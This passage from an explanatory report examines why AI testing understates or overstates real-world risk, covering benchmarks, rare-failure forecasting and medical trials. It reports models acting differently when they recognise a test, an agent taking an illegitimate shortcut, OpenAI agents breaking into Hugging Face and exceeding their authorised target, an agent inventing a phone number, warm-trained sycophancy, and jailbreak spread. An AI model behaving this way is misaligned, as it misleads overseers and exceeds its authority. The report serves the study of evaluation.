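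Retraining takes little computing power for the small models in these studies but would take a great deal for the largest language models. Agreement among the retrained copies also doesn't prove that they are correct, since every copy may have learned to look for grass.

### Updates, adaptive users and long conversations

The calculations so far treat a system as if it faced the same odds on every use. Chatbots depart from this in several ways.

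When a company updates its product, the trials from before the update are, strictly speaking, evidence about a different system. Most updates probably help, but a given one may not. Littlewood and Strigini note that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse the new fault could be. They cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where another repair is as likely to harm reliability as to improve it. The only direct way to rule out a new fault is to test the repaired program for a long time, and by then the company may have updated it again.

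Users change as well. Many people try to get around a chatbot's safeguards with specially worded requests, known as jailbreaks. Perhaps one attempt in a million succeeds at first. Once somebody posts the wording online, thousands of others can copy it, and a use that was too rare to appear in any test becomes common. In the formula above, the share of the worst context jumps because its error rate is high. Ordinary users also adapt, for instance by giving a chatbot harder tasks after it does well on easy ones.

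The trials in a test can also depend on one another. A developer who writes ten versions of each of 100 questions has 1,000 trials. But if a model always passes or fails all versions of a question together, they count as only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is 3% instead of 0.3%. A model can also behave differently in a test than in use if it detects that it is being tested.

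Even if the chance of a harmful reply is the same at every turn, the risk adds up over a long conversation. A chatbot with a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn has nearly a 5% chance of giving at least one in 50 turns. The chance may also change from turn to turn, because each reply depends on everything that came before, including the chatbot's own mistakes. Butler and Finelli considered changing failure rates in a footnote about flight software. In that case, testers would have to measure the rate separately at each point in the flight, starting from the states the program might be in by then. For a chatbot, that would mean testing the fiftieth turn after many different realistic sets of 49 earlier turns, rather than asking a thousand single questions.

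### Forecasting rare behavior

The rule of three gives weak results partly because it uses only whether each trial passed or failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use near misses. A language model's output is partly random, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the hundredth attempt. The chance that a request produces the unwanted behavior is its elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate this by sending the request many times or, in some cases, calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to words.

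Jones and colleagues then extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in a small test to the most dangerous ones in a larger set. Their method is based on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10^−4 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−2. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in requests. If it keeps halving at that rate, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of 10^−1, or 10%, and the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of 10^−0.5, or about 32%. The actual method extrapolates by fitting a line to the ten highest values in the test, and the exponent need not halve each time.

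Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tried the method on its Claude models. In one experiment they generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small samples to forecast the worst request in much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests, not just the worst, was too low 72% of the time.

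These results are impressive for such small samples, but most of them concern the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to calculate. In a more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers looked for any output that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The largest set Jones and colleagues forecast was about 1,000 times the size of the test. Deployed models handle billions of requests a day, a million times more than a test of a few thousand. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to that scale, but nobody has the data to check, and in one application their errors grew as they extrapolated further. They also assume that test requests and real ones come from the same source, and acknowledge that people who adapt their attacks would break this assumption.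 The method therefore helps a great deal when a model gets more requests of the same kind, but very little when the kind of request changes.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful prompts to make similar forecasts about the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. The set contained 309 requests, each worded in 25 ways, and the researchers split the prompts at random. Most of the 309 requests probably appeared in both parts, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the method works for new wordings of the same requests than that it works for new requests.

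### Searching for the worst case

Testers can search for rare failures rather than wait for them to occur. They can write hostile requests by hand, have a program adjust the wording until the model complies, or train a copy of the model to misbehave and see what it is capable of. A single success proves that the failure is possible, even if a million random trials did not produce it. Developers can then often fix it before release.

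However, a search doesn't produce a failure rate. Jones and colleagues point out that it can find wordings so strange that no user would type them, and can miss common failures because the program was adjusting the wrong thing. A search that finds no failures is reassuring only to the extent that the searchers were skilled and tried the kinds of attack that real users will. For failures that would be catastrophic even once, a search may still provide the best evidence available, since the exact rate matters less than whether anyone can cause the failure at all.

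### Prior knowledge

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects to Kalra and Paddock's calculation on the grounds that nobody judges a new car solely by its accident-free miles. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the writer thinks it more realistic to ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence they already had. Bayesian statistics can measure this by starting with a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and revising it based on the results.

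Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion about a software program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it even odds of lasting another t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds for the next thousand. To give even odds for the next million after the same test, the observer would have to start with as much confidence as 999,000 hours without failure would give, so nearly all of the conclusion would come from the prior.

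Such a prior needs its own evidence. A developer might point to earlier products made by the same method. If all ten of them were safe, and the observer again started with no opinion, the chance that the next is safe is 11/12, or about 92%. This assumes that the new product is like the old ones, which is hard to establish for a language model with new training data and abilities. The writer on the mailing list accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove this way. Prior knowledge can still support modest claims, and a company that has to state its prior must at least reveal how much of its confidence does not come from the test.

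### Limiting use to tested conditions

The most dependable response to the limits of testing is to claim less. Littlewood and Strigini describe British guidelines for nuclear power stations that barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 representative trials without a failure are enough to support a claim that the failure rate is that low. If a station needed to be safer, its designers had to add separate safeguards instead of claiming a lower failure rate for the software.

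Developers can also narrow the contexts in which people use an AI system. If a hospital fixes seven of the ten factors in the earlier example, for example by offering a tool in one language, to trained staff, for one purpose, only 125 combinations remain. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each would take about 37,500 trials without a failure, which is a lot of work but possible.

Somebody first has to describe those conditions accurately. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes doing so before choosing any tests, by interviewing the people who will use a system or be affected by it. Its example is a railway company that wants to rank job applicants with AI. The vendor intends the system only for ranking applicants before interviews, but recruiters under time pressure may take whoever is at the top of the list,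 and a test of the model alone would miss this. The proposal is sensible, but the paper gives only one example and doesn't test whether the approach leads to better predictions.

Limiting a system to the conditions it was tested in also has problems. A chatbot that refuses every question outside those conditions would be no use to the farmer on the hillside, who might have benefited from an imperfect answer. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant can advise people against using it for medical decisions but has trouble stopping them.

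A compromise is to release a system in stages. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in. The rule of three roughly estimates the risk at each stage. If a pilot of 10,000 uses produces no serious failures, the next 100,000 uses could still produce up to about 30. Expanding to only 20,000 uses would reduce that to about 6, but the release would take longer. This estimate holds only if the company hears about every serious failure in the pilot, and people who follow bad advice from a chatbot rarely report back.

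## What benchmark scores show

Before releasing a chatbot, a company usually tests the model on many benchmarks. The scores are easy to find and compare, so buyers, journalists and governments rely heavily on them. But each score measures how a model did on one set of questions under one set of conditions, so using it as evidence about a deployed system requires further assumptions.

### How a benchmark is built

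*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together stand for some ability. GSM8K, a widely used example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a set of word problems written by people, of the kind children get at school. A program marks an answer right only if it exactly matches the stored one, and the model's score is the percentage of its answers marked right. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of the scoring. When good answers can vary too much for exact matching, a person or another language model has to grade them.

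A benchmark gives every model the same questions and marks the answers the same way, so anyone can easily compare two models and repeat the comparison later. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) cites the statistician David Donoho, who credits such shared targets with much of the field's success over the past 50 years. Developers also use benchmarks to catch accidents. If an update lowers a model's arithmetic score by ten points, something has probably gone wrong, even if nobody agrees on what "mathematical reasoning" means.

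Benchmarks work best as evidence for narrow claims. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be generally valid as a measure of how well models do school mathematics, and doubt it only when people use it to measure logical reasoning in general.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark makers support their claims. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522, and human reviewers selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about each paper.

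About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, as often happens with concepts such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Many researchers also chose their questions for convenience, with 12.3% of the benchmarks drawing only on readily available material and another 27.0% drawing partly on it. This can bias a score. Questions from an exam that forbids calculators, for example, use numbers that are easy to work with, so they won't show how well a model handles harder ones. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

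Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. If two models answer the same 500 questions and score 80% and 83%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +8 percentage points when the scores are treated as independent. The lower-scoring model may therefore be the better one. Comparing the models question by question would usually narrow the interval.

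These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish outside the six conferences. It mostly measures what researchers reported, so a benchmark could be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of validity.

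Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and try them out on GSM8K:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear, though it doesn't separate reading comprehension from reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Slips in arithmetic can lower the score, so a program should do the final calculation |
| Choose representative questions | The writers worked from varied prompts, but rewording the questions would test models better |
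| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not a problem, since the questions were new |
| Prepare for leakage | It needs a set of questions that nobody publishes |
| Use statistics | Good: many questions, repeated runs and a measure of the spread |
| Analyse the errors | Missing at first, though other researchers later did it |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | It explains the advantages over earlier tests, but not the link to logical reasoning |

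### How a high score can mislead

Benchmark questions, or close paraphrases of them, often leak into training data, and Bean and colleagues expect this even when developers act in good faith. They think it has probably happened with GSM8K. Models scored significantly lower when researchers gave them a new set of similar problems.

Keeping the questions secret solves only part of this problem. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. A developer who hasn't seen the benchmark's questions can still write thousands of similar tasks and reward the model for solving them. The model may then become very good at tasks of that type but improve much less at the messier work the benchmark was supposed to represent.

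Multiple-choice questions allow other shortcuts. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 70% on average. If the right option tends to be the longest, the model can score even higher by learning that pattern. Kapoor and colleagues warn that training a model to always guess can raise its score on medical questions while making it worse at supporting clinical decisions.

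Scores also depend on how researchers word and deliver the questions. Small changes in wording can change a language model's answer. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 15 leading models received the same instructions either all at once or spread over several messages. Spreading them out lowered performance by about 39% on average, which would reduce a score of 90% to about 55%. People often explain what they want a piece at a time, so a benchmark of single, complete questions may well overstate how much help they will get.

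Finally, a benchmark can become too easy. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its very hard mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A saturated test can no longer show which of the best models is better, or how far their ability exceeds what it tests.

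That rise reflects real progress. For example, a model settled the invariant subspace problem, and it could not have relied on a leaked answer because the problem was unsolved. But researchers need ever harder tests to measure this progress. Kapoor and colleagues list several popular benchmarks whose makers have had to release successors within two years, and some of those successors are already approaching their limits.

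### How a score can understate ability

An AI agent can fail a benchmark task for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. It might encounter a CAPTCHA, reach a limit on requests, or get stuck on a badly made button. In actual use, a person could clear the obstacle in a few seconds, but a researcher running hundreds of automated tasks usually can't.

Cost is another reason. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which a group of Claude agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Repeating a task like that hundreds of times would cost millions of dollars, so benchmarks mostly consist of shorter tasks with smaller budgets. They also report average performance, which is what a customer needs to know, but a government preparing for new risks may care more about the best a model can do with plenty of money and some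 human help.

Safeguards can also lower a score. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers handled Claude Fable 5, whose safety filters flagged some of their questions. Testers could either count a flagged question as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that the older model took over on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the score, while counting the older model's answers makes the score partly a measure of a different model. Someone choosing a product should want results for the whole system, including its filters, while someone studying what the underlying model could do if misused should want results without them.

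### The warm-model experiment

Companies often train chatbots to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, investigated what else this changes. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and asked each original model and its warm version the same questions.

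The warm versions' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 4.9 points higher on trivia, and 7.4 points higher on average across four sets of questions. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The increase given in the paper's summary is 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages and presumably describes the models and conditions with the largest effects.

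The warm versions did about as well as the originals on two standard benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these tests on one of the four larger models would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions did about as well as the original models or better, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the errors.

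However, the questions that exposed the problem also came from benchmarks. Ibrahim and colleagues presented them as ordinary messages and, in some conditions, added a sentence about the user's feelings or beliefs. The experiment therefore strongly supports testing models in the contexts where people use them, but it is much weaker evidence against benchmarks in general. The size of the effect in current products is also unclear, because all five models date from 2024, companies may use more elaborate training, and messages that combine an emotional disclosure with a factual question may be fairly rare.

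### Evaluation awareness

A score can also mislead because the model recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anyone. The transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that pointed to a test.

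Asking these questions may make a model suspicious of every transcript, so Li and colleagues looked mainly at how well the scores ranked tests above real conversations. On their measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A result of 0.89 means that, given one random transcript of each kind, the model gives the test the higher score about 89% of the time.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. All three companies have since released stronger models. The exact scores depend on the choice of transcripts, partly because the models tended to classify conversations with Claude as real use. Other researchers have studied models' internal activity instead of their answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier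 trained on this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined.

It is harder to establish whether models act on this recognition. Anthropic's November 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 describes automated audits of the model's behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic said little about whether these choices made the model look better or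 worse, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when it is told that a task is part of a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from one task and a couple of days' work.

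By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models changed their behavior little when they mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. Both findings can be true because models differ and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

Behaving well in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence that it is trustworthy, because a model that behaves well only when observed would also pass. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 2% of them. If it mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 9% of real conversations, more than four times its rate in tests.

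Li and colleagues note that recognizing a simulation might also lead a model to behave badly, because it can tell that its actions have no real consequences. Bad behavior in a test therefore needs some interpretation too, although it proves that the model is capable of behaving that way.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation, the company built a test of whether a model would exceed its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI found that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the test results alongside the findings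 on evaluation awareness.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Comparing a model's test results with and without such an adjustment could show how much recognising a test affects its behaviour, but this requires access to the model's internals.

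### Tests closer to real use

Building tests from real conversations can make them more realistic. OpenAI does this with its Production Benchmarks, which consist of conversations representative of difficult cases from its products. Because OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, the error rates are much higher than they would be in everyday use. It also tests the model without the product's other safeguards. The results can show whether a new model handles hard cases better than the last one, but not how often users encounter problems.

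OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary tasks give a better idea of how often problems occur than hard cases do, but OpenAI's staff are not typical users.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend what they call open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent a long, messy task in a real setting and closely study how it carries out the task. In their first experiment, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing Apple's review. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable intervention after it lost track of where some login details were. Writing the app cost $25 in computing, while repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review cost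 about $975.

The researchers also learned from the agent's logs that it had invented a phone number for the App Store review. A benchmark that checked only whether the app worked would have missed this. The agent's success is weaker evidence about its reliability, because one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are hard to reproduce and can't be used to rank models, so they want them to complement benchmarks.

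Other researchers want to measure what AI does to the people who use it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built ImpactBench to test whether models behave in ways that experts associate with people's wellbeing. It contains 809 measures, covering subjects such as learning, health and relationships. For instance, a model is marked up for helping a student reason towards an answer and marked down for doing the assignment. In each test, a language model plays a teenager or an adult for six turns of conversation, and another model judges the tested model's replies.

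Ten leading models took part in 48,540 of these conversations, or six per measure for each model. They showed the desired behavior in 68.7% of evaluations of good behavior, but avoided the harmful behavior in only 53.1% of evaluations of harm. The scenarios deliberately put models under pressure, so it doesn't follow that nearly half of real conversations are harmful. In the conversations that experts reviewed, their majority verdict matched the judge's 83.3% of the time. ImpactBench measures what the models do, so the effect on a person's wellbeing has to be inferred from other research.

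*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which AI systems proved less useful than their test results had suggested. In one, a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own checks but missed 67% of sepsis cases in practice. The paper does not cover successes, so it cannot show how common such failures are. In a trial of medical advice, benchmarks also failed to predict how well people would do with a chatbot's help.

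Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring a system's utility as a change in what a person can do:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

Researchers would measure how an AI system changes what people can do, compared with either what they could do beforehand or what they could do now without the system. They would measure this separately for different groups of users and over time, because an average can hide harm to some people and a short test can miss a gradual loss of skill. For example, a student might write better essays with a chatbot's help but worse ones alone after a year of relying on it. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow real students, including some who didn't use the chatbot.

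## Controlled experiments with people

Researchers have run randomised trials of AI with clinicians in Kenya, professional programmers, women attending breast screening and people assessing medical symptoms. The results vary widely. AI helped radiologists find more cancers, slowed experienced programmers in early 2025, and did not measurably help people decide whether to see a doctor.

### Medical advice to the public

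Language models pass medical licensing exams comfortably, but someone who asks one about a worrying headache has to describe it, understand the reply and decide what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested how well people manage this.

The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, imagined being the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema. They chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, to use whatever they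 normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted health website.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action (where to go for help) in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did so in 47%, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. Participants chose the best course of action in about 43% of cases, with no significant difference between the groups.

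Some of the information never reached the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ performed worst on its own and best in conversation, but the conversation results have margins of error of about six points either way, so that ranking is uncertain. The researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important facts, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. One participant, whose scenario was gallstones, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

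Users also left relevant conditions out of their final answers in roughly half or more of the conversations where one came up. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The models were also inconsistent. Two people gave GPT-4o very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign that a good doctor would have asked about.

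Users with medical training seem to do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 68 students diagnosed patients from case descriptions. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The trial was small, and one of its cases was a rare disease that nobody in the control group identified, so the model had a lot of room to improve results. Still, the contrast with untrained users suggests that a chatbot's usefulness depends heavily on whether the user knows which details matter.

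### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while the people using it got fewer than 20% of their answers right. An exam question includes the important facts and a list of possible answers, so a patient's omissions can't affect the score. The benchmark may be a fair test of medical knowledge, but it lacks construct validity as a test of how well a model helps patients.

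The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, telling GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and consult each of the three models about a given scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their choices also varied far too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario did not predict how often real people would.

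This is a reason for caution about tests such as ImpactBench, in which a language model plays the user. Another simulation might do better, since this one used a single model from 2024 and a single set of instructions, but finding out would require comparing it with real users.

### Evidence on newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now badly out of date. A larger trial used DeepSeek's models from early 2025. Its registry record, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), gives a target of 6,360 participants in China and lists the trial as finished in July 2025, but includes no results. Participants first assessed a written case unaided, then tried again with either DeepSeek or a search engine. According to the record, the researchers planned to exclude anyone who took less than six minutes with DeepSeek or less than three with the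 search engine. The higher cutoff could leave more careful people in the DeepSeek group and make DeepSeek look better than it is.

Most tests of newer systems have no human users. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes one in which researchers gave 45 real patients' cases to 22 versions of ChatGPT, ten times each. The versions had to say whether each case was an emergency, needed a doctor or could be treated at home. Accuracy rose at first but has improved very little since GPT-4. Ramaswamy and colleagues, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), tested the health service OpenAI launched in January 2026. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The first test found ChatGPT too cautious and the second found it not cautious enough, but both may be right because they used different cases and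 different versions.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) examines how models respond to a vague first message. In one case, a patient writes that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. Later messages reveal that the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin dose and is breathing strangely, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. The researchers ran four such cases on three recent models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In nine of the 12 conversations, the model gave advice on home care in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions.

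That number fell from nine to zero when the models were given a short instruction to ask questions first. The instruction was less effective at getting them to ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply without the instruction, and only one did with it. Each model ran each case only once, so the exact numbers mean little. The experiment still suggests that incomplete information remains a problem for newer models and that developers could fix part of it with little effort.

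Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they corrected or added to as many as six. By the rule of three, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot did better or worse than a nurse or a paper form.

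### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians know which symptoms to ask about, so giving the AI to them might avoid some of these problems. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried this with a tool called AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training. As the officer fills in the patient's record, the tool sends the text to GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. If the signal is red, the officer must acknowledge a warning but can still ignore the advice.

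In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, avoiding about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. These figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool.

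There are several reasons for caution about these figures. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more could improve the notes more than the care. Penda also coached the clinicians who had the tool and told them how they ranked against colleagues at resolving red warnings, so the study measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. In the first month, before the coaching, these clinicians left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than the control group. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Chance could easily explain that difference, and fewer than 40% of the patients responded.

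A separate trial then measured whether patients did better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients after three and 14 days, and family doctors judged each reported failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

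Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The notes and decisions did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a higher rating from reviewers were 74% greater with the tool for diagnoses and 71% greater for treatment plans.

Better decisions may not have led to clearly better health because so many patients with common illnesses recover anyway, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians had fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed another 57.3%.

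### Raw rates and the adjusted ratio

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after statistical adjustment the trial's result leans the other way. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't. Dividing the odds with AI by the odds without it gives

(102/4,591) ÷ (94/4,560) ≈ 1.08

which means that the raw odds of failure were 8% higher with AI. Agweyu and colleagues then adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, and got an odds ratio of 0.77. In other words, the odds were 23% lower with AI.

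The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but the most likely reason is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the control group. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Clinics differ in how sick their patients are, and an imbalance of this kind can reverse a comparison. Here is an invented example:

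| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 failures in 1,000 (4%) | 90 in 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 in 3,000 (1%) | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 in 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 in 4,000 (2.45%) |

AI does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients are at the clinic that treats sicker people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic avoids this by comparing patients at the same clinic. Consistent with this explanation, the estimated effect favoured AI at 14 of the 16 real clinics. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

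The adjusted ratio is the better estimate of the tool's effect, but its confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08. At a baseline failure rate of 2%, the tool could be preventing about nine failures per 1,000 patients or causing nearly two. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and the interval only just rules out an effect that large. A smaller benefit is still quite plausible, as is no benefit. The trial also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These are small shares of the total, but each group had only about 100 failures, so a few more among the missing patients would shift the result.

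### Felt and measured productivity

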